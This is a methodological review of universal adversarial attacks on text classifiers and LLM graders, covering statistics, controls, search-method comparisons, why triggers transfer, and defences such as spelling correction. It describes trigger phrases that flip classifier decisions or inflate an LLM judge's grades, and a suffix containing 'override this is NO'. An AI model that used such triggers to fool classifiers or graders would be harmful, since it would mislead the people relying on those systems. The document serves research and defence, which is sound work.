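A search returns the candidate with the best score, and the best of many scores usually overstates how well that candidate works. Suppose a search tests 5,000 independent phrases on ten texts, and each phrase flips 20% of texts of that kind. The chance that a given phrase flips at least six of the ten is 0.64%, so about 32 phrases will do so by luck. About four will flip at least seven. Someone who looks only at the ten search texts will therefore pick a phrase that seems to work 70% or 80% of the time but actually works 20% of the time.

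This is selection bias, which a larger search set reduces but doesn't remove. With a hundred texts, the best of the 5,000 phrases would still score about 36%.

The bias is usually smaller in a real search. Most candidates are slight variations on a few phrases, so 5,000 of them provide far fewer than 5,000 independent chances of a lucky score. Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. But a high score on ten texts is still weak evidence. If ten of the 5,000 phrases truly flip 50% of texts and the rest flip 20%, about four of the good phrases will flip at least six of the ten texts, and so will about 32 of the others. A phrase that scores this high therefore has only about a one in nine chance of being good.

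### Testing on new texts

A held-out set removes the bias because its texts played no part in choosing the phrase. Whichever of the 32 lucky phrases the researcher picks, its true flip rate is 20%, so it will flip six of 30 new texts on average. It would flip 13 or more texts (at least 43%) only about three times in a thousand. A flip rate of 43% on 30 held-out texts is therefore much stronger evidence than 60% on the ten search texts.

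A held-out set removes the bias only if the researcher doesn't also use it to choose the phrase. Testing all 32 phrases on the same 30 held-out texts and reporting the best would give about 36% on average, so the bias would return. A third set solves the problem. The researcher searches on the first set, chooses among the finalists on the second, and measures the winner once on the third. Rerunning the search with new settings until the held-out result looks good is also selection, and it is harder for readers to detect.

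The search set and the held-out set must not share near-copies either. A held-out reply that quotes most of a newsgroup post from the search set is hardly a new text. The classifier may also have already processed a text that is new to the search, as may have happened with the coevolved spelling rules. A result on such texts doesn't show how the modification works on texts that the classifier has never processed.

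### How precise is a flip rate?

Even an unbiased flip rate is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, computed by a method that should include the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula for a flip rate *p* measured on *n* texts is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages over many texts follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes from 3 to 100 items. Even with 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and describe the "exact" interval as safe but wider than necessary. The table compares three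 of these methods.

| Texts flipped | Flip rate | Usual formula | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11% | 0% to 12% |
| 3 of 30 | 10% | −1% to 21% | 3% to 26% | 2% to 27% |
| 13 of 30 | 43% | 26% to 61% | 27% to 61% | 25% to 63% |
| 114 of 264 | 43% | 37% to 49% | 37% to 49% | 37% to 49% |

The choice of method for calculating a confidence interval for the flip rate matters most when few texts flip. If 0 of 30 texts flip, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. If 3 of 30 flip, its interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. With 264 texts, the three methods give about the same interval.

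Thirty texts are enough to show that a phrase works but not how well. At a flip rate of 43%, the 95% confidence interval is about 35 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish a phrase that flips a third of all texts from one that flips more than half. Halving the width takes four times as many texts.

The interval in the last row is too narrow to forecast the result on a new dataset, because the 264 texts come from only nine datasets. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem for tests with several questions about one passage, and they find that the standard correction for such clusters also fails on small samples. Counting each dataset as one observation gives a wider interval, 27% to 60%, which is about what 35 independent texts would give. Liu and colleagues would need more datasets to narrow it, because more texts from the same nine would hardly help.

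### Controls

A high flip rate on held-out texts shows that the modified texts fool the classifier, but the search may not be the reason. Each control in the table tests a simpler explanation for the flips. The results are for the suffixes that Liu and colleagues found, which flipped 114 of the 264 held-out texts.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified text | The classifier was already getting these texts wrong | 0 of 264 flipped |
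| Neutral text of equal length | Any extra words would have the same effect | 0 of 264 flipped, with a shorter note |
| The suffix's own tokens, shuffled | The words work in any order | 0 of 264 flipped |
| The unsearched starting phrase | The researcher had already found the weakness by hand | 0 of 264 flipped |
| The same number of random edits | Any damage to the text would have the same effect | Applies to rules and policies |
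| Repeated queries | The flip was a chance variation in the model's output | Majority of ten queries required |

The neutral note, "note: filed below already", has only four words, while the suffixes have 10 to 27 tokens, so the note doesn't fully rule out an effect of length. The shuffled suffixes control for length because they are about as long as the originals, and they also contain the same odd words and symbols.

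The starting phrase matters most when a person has put a lot of work into it. Any flips it causes by itself, like those of the two emails mentioned earlier, are not a result of the search.

The best control for a spelling rule is to make the same number of edits in each text as the rule does, but at random places. Li and colleagues' comparison with random search doesn't control for the number of edits, because random rules may make fewer.

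Repeated queries are needed only for models whose output varies. If Jev gives the wrong answer to a certain text 30% of the time, that text has a 30% chance of being counted as flipped after a single query. Requiring at least six wrong answers out of ten lowers that chance to about 5%.

### How many texts a rule changes, and how many of those it flips

A trigger changes every text, so its flip rate is easy to interpret. For a rule, the flip rate is the product of two numbers:

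flip rate = coverage × flip rate among the texts that the rule changes.

Suppose two invented rules are each tested on 1,000 correctly classified texts. Rule A changes 900 texts and flips 180 of them, while Rule B changes 50 and flips 40. A has the higher flip rate, at 18% against 4%, but flips only 20% of the texts it changes, compared with 80% for B. A spammer would prefer A, but a developer might learn more from B, because the classifier depends almost completely on whatever B alters.

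The word rules that Ribeiro and colleagues found flip between 1% and 4% of correct answers. Without knowing what share of texts each rule changes, one can't tell whether the model is slightly sensitive to a common word or extremely sensitive to a rare one. The spelling rules are easier to interpret. If the rule that fooled the classifier on 38.67% of texts is the same one that changed 94% of them, it fooled the classifier on 41% of the texts it changed, so most of its failures were on texts it changed rather than texts it didn't match.

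Low coverage also makes the second number hard to measure. Rule B would change only one or two of 30 held-out texts, so getting 30 changed texts takes about 600. The changed texts are also not typical. A rule that edits "brilliant" applies mainly to favourable reviews, and the classifier's prediction for some of them may depend heavily on that one word. Random edits should therefore be made to the same texts that the rule changed.

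### Comparing search methods fairly

Papers that introduce a new search method usually claim that it beats older ones. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that the comparisons behind such claims often change several things at once. For example, TextFooler was compared with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, but the two attacks used different tests to reject unsuitable rewrites.

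Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search method in attacks on single texts. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on business reviews, film reviews and inference pairs, taking replacement words from three sources. Within each source, they gave every search method the same candidate words and constraints. They also had to repair two of the methods, because the original versions could combine two permitted rewrites into a forbidden one.

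Greedy search tries every replacement at every position, keeps the best result, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several results, here the eight best. Importance ranking first estimates how much each word matters, for instance by deleting it, and then replaces words in that order. Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of rewrites towards the best ones found so far. The table shows their results against BERT on film reviews with two of the sources of replacement words: neighbours in an embedding space, and HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

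| Search method | Success, embedding neighbours | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6% | 12 | 48.8% | 49 |
| Importance ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 29 | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% | 516 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

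Changing the source of words has a larger effect than changing the search method. With embedding neighbours, the best and worst methods differ by only five percentage points, while switching to HowNet raises every method by at least 31 points. The search method matters more with HowNet, where the gap between methods grows to 34 points. Even so, the weakest search with HowNet would still appear far better than the strongest search with embedding neighbours.

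Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and word source, the genetic algorithm needed more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm optimisation's success rate was on average 1.2% higher than beam search's, but it needed about six times as many queries.

Which method is best also depends on the query budget. For a text ten times as long, greedy search needs up to a hundred times as many queries and importance ranking about ten times as many, while the genetic algorithm's maximum doesn't depend on length. In both sets of reviews, importance ranking did better when the attacker had few queries, and greedy and beam search overtook it when there were more. On the short inference pairs, ranking the words used more queries than it saved. A single success rate can't show these differences, so a fair report gives success rates at several budgets. Among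 recent papers on attacks that see only the classifier's labels, *PivotAttack* (2026) reports success at six budgets from 50 to 500 queries, and *LBA* (2026) reports, at several budgets, how much of the text each attack changes and how similar the result is to the original.

### When random choices do almost as well

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, used the same benchmark to ask whether a search is needed. Their own method, which estimates a gradient from queries, barely improved on the existing ones, so they tried much simpler methods. One goes through the words in random order, tries one random permitted substitute for each, and keeps the substitute if it raises the attack's score. Others always try the closest permitted substitute or the farthest.

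Under strict constraints, one random pass fooled BERT on 11.5% of film reviews, using about five queries per review. Repeating the passes raised the success rate to 17.3% with 15 queries. The best search reached 22.0% with about 2,500 queries. On inference pairs, repeated random passes reached 18.7%, compared with 21.2% for the best search.

The searches had very few substitutes to choose from, because the constraints required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its substitute. At that threshold, words in the embedding space have 0.72 neighbours on average, and those with at least one neighbour have an average of 2.63. Further tests of grammar and meaning reject some of these. When a word has only two or three permitted substitutes, picking one at random is often as good as testing them all.

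Without constraints, nearly every method succeeded on nearly every text, so success rates again differed little. Repeated random passes fooled BERT on 98.7% of film reviews with 16 queries each, but they changed 37.5% of the words. Beam search needed 2,504 queries and changed 8.9%. The random passes could also change the same word more than once, which the other methods could not, so they weren't all searching the same space.

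Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict and its models too easy to fool. This is a fair objection to using the benchmark to compare search methods, but it doesn't justify loosening the constraints when measuring how vulnerable a classifier is, because Morris and colleagues found that looser constraints mostly let in rewrites that changed the meaning.

The two studies also differ on how many queries the genetic algorithm uses on film reviews, with BERT and embedding neighbours. Yoo and colleagues report 516 and Berger and colleagues report 2,659, though both used the TextAttack library. The cause is unclear, but a change to the library between the two studies might explain the difference.

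### What carries over to universal searches

These experiments attacked each text separately, so their rankings may not hold for universal searches. A trigger search has far more than two or three options per position. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word triggers, so a random search could fall much further behind. But random sampling almost matched gradient search when Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed insults as triggers, because so many triggers worked. Running a random search with the same budget is the simplest way to find out whether a task is hard enough for comparing search methods.

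The search space, constraints and budget also need to be fixed for a universal search. The budget should count every query made before the result, including tests of each candidate on each search text, repeat measurements, and any earlier searches that supplied the starting phrase, such as the email searches by Liu and colleagues. If those earlier searches were left out, a method that started from an arbitrary phrase with the same nominal budget would be at a disadvantage.

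Universal searches also need to be repeated more often than they usually are. Yoo and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 500 to 1,000 texts in each setting, so every success rate averages over hundreds of searches. A universal search produces only one phrase, and testing it on a thousand held-out texts measures that phrase precisely but covers only one result of the method. Running each method several times, with different random seeds and search sets, would show how much the results vary.

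When two phrases are tested on the same held-out texts, only the texts where their results differ help show which is better. Suppose one phrase flips the classifier's prediction on 13 of 30 texts, and the other flips it on nine of those 13 and no others. The results differ on four texts, all in favour of the first phrase. If the phrases were equally good, all four would still favour the same phrase one time in eight. A gap of 13 percentage points on 30 texts is therefore weak evidence that one phrase is better.

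In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) find that the problem Yoo and colleagues described persists in research on triggers. Researchers report an improvement with each new method, but they use different models and settings and often add a new objective, so readers can't tell how much the search itself contributed. Ben-Tov and Sharif add that small changes in implementation have sometimes produced large gains. Their software therefore separates the model, the loss, the search method and the input texts, so a researcher can change one and keep the other three fixed.

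Search methods can be divided into three families. Gradient-based methods swap tokens, continuous-relaxation methods work in the embedding space and convert the result to real tokens, and query-only methods just evaluate the loss. Query-only methods can therefore use any measure of success, including flip rate. Some of them need more than ordinary text access, such as the ability to submit tokens directly or read the model's full raw scores.

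The last table divides the trigger searches in the same way and adds the methods that produce rules and policies. Each forward or backward pass covers a whole batch of texts.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based trigger search | Gradients and token embeddings | One forward and one backward pass, then one forward pass per shortlisted word (60 for three positions) | The estimate is unreliable for words far from the current one |
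| Continuous relaxation | Gradients, and the ability to feed in embeddings that match no word | One forward and one backward pass | Rounding to real words can undo the effect |
| Evolutionary phrase search (query-only) | Probabilities | Candidates × texts (640 queries per generation on Jev) | Many wasted queries, and possible dependence on the starting phrase |
| Coevolved spelling rules (query-only) | Labels | One query per rule for each text it changes | Useless edits get credit for what their partners do |
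| Word rules from paraphrases (query-only) | Predictions | One query per rule for each text it matches | Each rule flips few texts |
| Learned editing policy (query-only) | Probabilities | About one query per edit during training, up to 1.6 million in total for XARELLO | Expensive training, and some policies need further queries for every new text |

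## Why does one modification work on many texts and models?

A held-out test can show that one phrase fools a classifier on hundreds of texts, but not why. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true. The classifier may have learned a misleading link between a word and a class from its training data. Different classifiers may share a weakness because they use the same pre-trained word embeddings. A language model may also react to a certain pattern of words regardless of its task.

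### Words that give the class away

A dataset artefact is an accidental pattern in the training data that lets a classifier guess the label without doing the task. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences in SNLI, the inference dataset that Wallace and colleagues used. An easy way to contradict "a man is playing a guitar" is to write that nobody is playing, or that the man is asleep. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "nobody" is therefore often right.

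Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word goes with a class:

PMI(*word*, *class*) = log [ *p*(*word*, *class*) ÷ ( *p*(*word*) × *p*(*class*) ) ]

The numerator is the share of training examples that contain the word and belong to the class. The denominator is what that share would be if the word and the class were unrelated, so an unrelated pair has a PMI of zero. Suppose the three inference classes are equally common and a word occurs in the second sentence of 600 examples, of which 540 are labelled "contradiction", 30 "neutral" and 30 "follows". Its PMI is log(0.9 ÷ 0.333) = 0.99 with "contradiction" and log(0.05 ÷ 0.333) = −1.90 with "follows".

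A naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word as separate evidence, would add the difference between these two numbers, 0.99 + 1.90 = 2.89, to the log-odds of "contradiction" against "follows" in every text that contains the word. That multiplies the odds by 18, enough to flip any "follows" prediction made at odds below 18 to 1. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but a word can still push their predictions on most texts toward the same label.

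Raw PMI overrates rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of 1.10 with that class, which is higher than the PMI of the word in the example. Wallace and colleagues therefore add 100 to each count before computing PMI. This lowers the rare word's PMI to about 0.01 and the example word's to 0.76.

They then looked up the PMI ranks of the triggers from their gradient search, ten for each target class. All ten triggers for "contradiction" were in the top 3% of words for that class, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten for "neutral" were in the top 2%. The ten for "follows" fit this pattern less well, since only five were in the top 5% and "conspicuous" ranked below more than three quarters of all words.

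A second test took triggers from the PMI ranking instead of searching for them. One model classified 89.46% of the "follows" pairs correctly. Putting "no" in front of the second sentence reduced its accuracy to 2.26%, "naked" to 3.77% and "tv" to 1.45%. "Nobody", the trigger found by search, reduced it to 0.15%. Counting words in the training data therefore produced triggers almost as strong as those from a search with full access to the model.

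"Tv" is the most convincing of these words because, unlike "nobody", it isn't a negation that might change the correct label. A control with randomly chosen words would strengthen the case further, since any stray word at the start of a sentence might cause some errors.

### Why contradictions resisted

Triggers had much less effect on contradiction pairs than on "follows" pairs. Averaged over the five best triggers, accuracy on contradictions fell by 8, 18 and 19 percentage points on the three models, compared with about 90 points on "follows" pairs. The errors went almost entirely to one class. With "joyously" in front, one model labelled 29% of the contradictions neutral and only 0.03% "follows", down from 5% without a trigger.

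Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict "follows" when the second sentence repeats many words from the first. A fixed trigger can't exploit this overlap, because each pair would need different words. Adding a word that isn't in the first sentence lowers the proportion of shared words, which fits the result for "joyously".

They didn't test this explanation, but it could be tested with a rewriting rule that copies the first sentence in front of the second, so that "a man is asleep" becomes "a man is playing a guitar and a man is asleep". If the second sentence contradicted the first, the longer one does too, so the correct label is still "contradiction". If the models then often answered "follows", word overlap would be the likely reason, and the resistance of contradictions would be specific to triggers.

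### Where counting words is not enough

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues (not the group that evolved spelling rules) looked for artefacts in other tasks. One trigger word that makes a classifier label news items as business is "quickinfo", which looks like a remnant of web markup. All 1,813 of its occurrences in the training data are in business news. Another is "Spitzer", with 220 of its 238 occurrences in business news. These words are weak evidence that a new article concerns business, but they predict the label very well in this dataset.

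The evidence from film reviews is weaker. Li, Liu and colleagues tested each of the five words with the highest PMI as a one-word trigger. The triggers fooled an LSTM on 10% to 20% of reviews and a convolutional network on 10% to 50%, but never fooled a small network built on self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate words. All 15 results are multiples of 10%, so the test may have used few reviews. The word counts also look wrong. The target class was "negative", yet only one of the 30 occurrences of "mess" was reportedly in that class.

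Reading comprehension is a clearer counterexample. Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. They added a false answer, such as "new york", surrounded by trigger words. On "where" questions, triggers from the gradient search made the model choose the false answer 43% to 47% of the time. The false answer alone succeeded 17% of the time, and surrounding it with the best of 20 random selections of high-PMI words raised that only to 20%.

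The model was apparently using a different shortcut. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question. The model seems to pick a phrase of the right type, such as a place name after "where", and make little use of the rest of the question. It may well have learned this from its training data too, but a table of words and classes wouldn't show it.

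### Do shared word embeddings explain transfer?

If triggers exploit dataset artefacts, they should transfer between models trained on the same data, even if the models represent words differently. Wallace and colleagues searched for their inference triggers on two models that used GloVe, a published table of word embeddings. They then tested the triggers on a third model, not used in the search, that had ELMo's context-dependent embeddings. "Nobody" reduced this model's accuracy on "follows" pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%, and "never" reduced it to 0.15%. Across five triggers, its accuracy fell by an average of 90 percentage points, slightly more than the accuracy of either model used in the search.

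Shared word embeddings can't explain why the modification worked on the third model, because that model didn't use GloVe. But it was trained on the same pairs as the two models used in the search, and it had the same design as one of them apart from its embeddings. Dataset artefacts are therefore the more likely explanation, though the result doesn't rule out a weakness in the design.

Li, Liu and colleagues separated the two factors more systematically. They trained three kinds of network, each with four kinds of embedding: learned from the training texts, taken from GloVe, taken from FastText (which is similar to GloVe), or produced by BERT. They kept the pre-trained embeddings fixed during training. The table shows how often each network labelled a positive review negative when a three-word trigger from the gradient search was added. The figures include reviews the network would have got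 wrong anyway, so they are somewhat higher than flip rates.

| Embeddings | Films: LSTM | Films: convolutional | Films: self-attention | Businesses: LSTM | Businesses: convolutional | Businesses: self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the reviews | 53% | 100% | 43% | 55% | 100% | 15% |
| GloVe | 43% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 91% | 97% |
| FastText | 85% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 98% |
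| BERT | 43% | 25% | 16% | 16% | 24% | 10% |

Universal triggers do not require pre-trained embeddings, since one trigger fooled the convolutional networks on every review when the networks had learned their own embeddings. But the pre-trained embeddings GloVe and FastText made the self-attention network far easier to fool. Li, Liu and colleagues' conclusion that self-attention resists artefacts therefore holds only for the version without these embeddings. The self-attention network also has only one self-attention layer, so it is a poor guide to full transformers. Xu and colleagues greatly reduced a transformer's accuracy on unfair contract clauses with one trigger.

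To measure transfer, Li, Liu and colleagues took triggers found on an LSTM and tried them on the other networks. They divided each success rate by the rate for a trigger found on the target network itself, so a score of 1 means the transferred trigger did equally well. Each range in the next table covers the three kinds of network.

| Trigger found on an LSTM with | Films: FastText | Films: GloVe | Films: BERT | Businesses: FastText | Businesses: GloVe | Businesses: BERT |
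|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.93–1 | 0.70–1 | 0.02–0.12 | 0.42–1 | 0–0.20 | 0–0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.82–1 | 0.96–1 | 0.02–0.12 | 0–0.31 | 0.31–1 | 0–0.43 |
| BERT | 0–0.10 | 0–0.01 | 1–1.56 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.15–0.37 | 0.67–1 |

On film reviews, triggers transferred readily between networks using GloVe and FastText embeddings. These embeddings come from different training methods, so the networks mainly shared the reviews they trained on. This again fits the explanation that triggers exploit artefacts in the dataset.

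For business reviews, by contrast, a trigger found on the LSTM with FastText scored 0.80 on the convolutional network with FastText but only 0.20 on the LSTM with GloVe. Both LSTMs had the same design and training data, so the embeddings must account for most of that gap. One possible reason is vocabulary size, which is about 747,000 entries for business reviews and 17,000 for film reviews. A search over the larger vocabulary is more likely to find a word with an unusual embedding in one particular table.

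The scores for BERT can make weak results look strong because they come from dividing by a small number. The 0.44 in the table comes from a trigger that succeeded on 6% of reviews, compared with 14% for one found on the target network. That 6% may be ordinary errors, since the FastText and GloVe triggers get almost identical scores on the BERT networks, as one would expect if neither had any effect. Li, Liu and colleagues also mention that Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for attacks on single texts, where the network's design mattered more than its embeddings.

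Another of their experiments helps explain why one trigger works on so many texts. They ran the trigger search on ten variants of a single review, made by adding small random changes to its embeddings. For film reviews, 16 of the 21 trigger words also appeared in triggers from the full search, which used hundreds of reviews. These words must therefore reflect something about the classifier that depends little on the review. The overlap was much smaller for news (two words of six) and business reviews (one of eight), although the triggers often still worked.

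Sharing a whole pre-trained model might matter more than sharing an embedding table. According to Liu and colleagues, *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-Based Learning Paradigm* (2022) found triggers on a pre-trained language model that also misled classifiers fine-tuned from it for various tasks. The search didn't need data from those tasks, so the weakness presumably came from the pre-trained model.

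### From a small language model to larger ones

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, tested transfer between language models that graded texts from 1 to 5. They built phrases one word at a time, adding the dictionary word that most increased the average grade from FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters. They then appended the same phrases to texts graded by larger models. The table shows the average grade for overall quality before and after adding a four-word phrase.

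| Model | Summaries: before | Summaries: after | Conversations: before | Conversations: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (used in the search) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

The phrases transferred well to Llama 2 but hardly at all to Mistral, and they lowered the grades GPT-3.5 gave. Shorter phrases sometimes transferred better. Three words raised the average grade GPT-3.5 gave conversations from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding a fourth undid the gain. Raina and colleagues suspect that longer phrases fit the peculiarities of the small model too closely. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that, in reading comprehension, removing words from a trigger weakened it on the model used in the search but sometimes made it much stronger on another.

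Transfer was better when the models graded how well a reply continued a conversation. Mistral's average grade rose from 2.01 to 3.27 when a four-word phrase was added. The printed results for GPT-3.5 on this task are all identical to those for FlanT5-xl, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Mistral's averages never exceeded 3.3, so the claim that the phrases made the larger models give every text the maximum grade is too strong.

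The phrases are mostly praise, such as "informative supercomplete impeccable ovated". Praise probably appears alongside high grades in almost any large collection of text, so models could learn the same association without sharing weights or embeddings. All four models are several generations old, and the experiment is mainly useful as an early example of phrases that transfer from a small language model to larger ones.

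### One phrase on several tasks

A phrase can also transfer between tasks on the same model. Liu and colleagues tested this on Jev with the nine suffixes from their evolutionary search. They added each suffix to 20 held-out texts from each of the other eight datasets, so both the texts and the task changed in all 72 pairs of suffix and dataset.

The suffixes flipped 18% of the texts on average, but the flip rate was at least 50% in 11 pairs and below 20% in 51. The strongest suffix came from full research papers, where the task was to decide whether a paper is about computer science. It flipped 90% to 100% of the news items, encyclopedia entries, patent abstracts, research abstracts and newsgroup posts, and 45% of the court decisions. It caused more than a third of all the flips, while each of the other eight flipped at most 13% of the texts on average.

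The suffixes found for news items and for research abstracts flipped only 10% of held-out texts, but another suffix, 14 tokens long, flips at least 18 of 20 texts in each task. The low rates reflected the limits of the search and were not evidence that Jev is robust on these tasks.

Oddly, the same suffix flipped only 50% of the held-out research papers, where the stopping rule did not require the search to find a stronger one. Experiments on emails also suggest that a suffix able to affect a paper of 2,831 tokens will not necessarily flip a news item of 50. Liu and colleagues tested six suffixes, each found on a single long email, on other emails. The suffixes flipped 74% of the long emails but only 12% to 26% of the short ones.

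The searches that found the nine suffixes also all began from the same phrase, a question about whether the negative answer is accurate. The suffixes are therefore not independent discoveries, and this shared starting point may have led the searches towards the same weakness.

### What happens when the phrase changes

Liu and colleagues altered the suffixes and retested them on the held-out texts of their own datasets to find out which parts matter.

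| Change to the suffix | Texts flipped |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Delete the word "question" | 4% |
| Replace "no" or "false" with its opposite | 3% |
| Delete "no" or "false" | 0% |
| Keep only "no" or "false" | 0% |
| Shuffle the tokens | 0% |

The percentages combine all the datasets to which a change applies, but the effect sometimes persisted on individual datasets. Suffixes with the opposite answer word still flipped 27% of the short questions, and the suffix for research papers still flipped 27% without the word "question".

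Simple links between words and answers don't easily explain the shuffling result, because shuffling changes only the order of the words. But Liu and colleagues tried only one shuffle per suffix, so other orders might work. In reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around each false answer ten times. For "when" questions, the average success rate fell from 39% to 21%, but the best shuffle reached 38%.

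Flip rates also exaggerate how fragile the suffixes are. Most of the original suffixes leave the average probability of the wrong answer close to one half, so a modest loss of strength would stop most flips. A shuffled suffix that raised the probability of the wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.40 on every text would have a flip rate of 0% in the table. The average probability of the wrong answer for each altered suffix would show how much of the effect remains.

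### Instruction or pattern?

Several results from Liu and colleagues suggest that Jev doesn't treat the suffixes as instructions. Plain commands and false claims about the answer changed none of its correct decisions in 10,240 paired tests on emails. Adding a warning to the question to ignore instructions in the text raised the number of flipped texts from 122 to 155 of 264. The warning contains the words "question", "label" and "output", and it seems to supply a missing part of the pattern. When the word "question" was left out of the suffix for encyclopedia entries, the suffix flipped none of the 30 texts without the warning, but all 30 with it.

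The suffixes' effect also depended on the form of the answer. The five that kept the question from the starting phrase flipped many yes/no answers, but they flipped none of 150 when Jev had to choose between two named options. If they worked as an instruction to answer "no", they should have affected both forms. Liu and colleagues conclude that the suffix looks like a second question with its own answer, which Jev uses as evidence about the real question.

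This explains those five suffixes well, but not the other four. On short questions, news items, forum posts and newsgroup posts, the warning reduced flipped texts from 42 to seven, and the suffixes also flipped some choices between named options. One would expect both results if Jev were partly following an instruction or accepting a claim about the answer. The forum suffix includes "override this is NO". Jev may therefore have more than one weakness, and an evolutionary search will exploit whichever it finds first.

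The ablations also don't explain how Jev came to treat a stray question as evidence. Nobody outside TypeSafe can count how often similar wording appeared with a negative answer in Jev's training data. The cause could be an artefact like the one behind the word "nobody", but involving a whole phrase, or it could be how the model combines a question with a text.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

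Dataset artefacts are the best-supported explanation, but mainly for natural language inference, where word counts alone predict strong triggers and the triggers also work on a model with different embeddings. Shared embeddings better explain transfer between business-review classifiers, because transfer there depended on the embeddings while the data stayed the same. Neither explains why word order matters so much for Jev.

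Li, Liu and colleagues varied the embeddings and the network but not the data, so the most useful next experiment would change only the data. Someone could remove pairs from the inference dataset until words such as "nobody" and "tv" were equally common in all three classes, then retrain the same network with the same embeddings and test the original triggers again. A second network, trained after removing the same number of pairs at random, would show how much of any change came from having less data.

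If artefacts are the cause, the old triggers should lose most of their effect only on the balanced network, and a new search should find words linked to any remaining artefacts. If the triggers still work on that network, the cause must be the embeddings or the network's design, and repeating the test with other embeddings would show which.

Outsiders can't retrain Jev, but they could try the suffix that works best against it on similar models from other companies. If it also worked on these separately trained models, that would suggest that the cause is something common to how such models learn to answer questions. If it failed on all of them, the cause would more likely be specific to Jev.

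## What protects a classifier?

Most defences work against only one kind of modification. A spelling corrector can turn "fnuny" back into "funny", but "zoning tapping" contains no misspellings to correct. The table shows the likely effect of each defence against an attacker who has not prepared for it.

| Defence | Nonsense trigger | Fluent trigger | Spelling rule | Word rule or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
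| Spelling correction | Little effect | Little effect | Undoes many edits | Little effect |
| Fluency filter | Catches many | Catches few | Catches some | Catches few |
| Blocking a known phrase | Stops that phrase | Stops that phrase | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Retraining on what a search found | Helps | Helps | Uncertain | Helps against known rules |
| Decoy triggers | Catches most that gradients find | Untested | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
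| Query limits | Slow a black-box search | Slow a black-box search | Slow a black-box search | Slow a black-box search |

### Spelling correction

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a separate network in front of the classifier to predict which word the writer meant. This word recogniser receives the first letter of each word, the last letter, and the letters in between without their order, so "funny" and "fnuny" are identical to it. It also uses the surrounding words. The researchers trained it on film reviews that they had misspelled on purpose.

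The defense was tested by trying every permitted edit on each review, stopping if one changed the label. An edit could swap two letters, or delete, insert or mistype one. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

| System | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Trained on random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Retrained on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
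| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser with a larger model for unfamiliar words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser that replaces unfamiliar words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best recogniser recovered most of the accuracy lost to misspellings, but it lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews by two percentage points. Retraining BERT barely helped, because what it learned about some misspelled words didn't carry over to others.

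The last recogniser gets more words wrong than the one above it (10.6% against 6.9%) but protects BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, which is the number of different inputs an attacker can get through to the classifier divided by the number of misspellings tried. If the recogniser turns ten misspellings of "brilliant" into three different words ("brilliant", "brilliance" and "a"), the sensitivity is 0.3. Replacing every unfamiliar word with "a" leaves an attacker fewer options.

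Sensitivity also explains why BERT lost more accuracy than a simpler network with a whole-word vocabulary, whose accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit. The simpler network treats all unknown words alike, whereas BERT splits each misspelling into different pieces. This casts some doubt on the idea that a classifier using pieces of words would better resist the coevolved spelling rules. However, those rules are universal, so they can't be tailored to produce the most damaging misspelling for each text.

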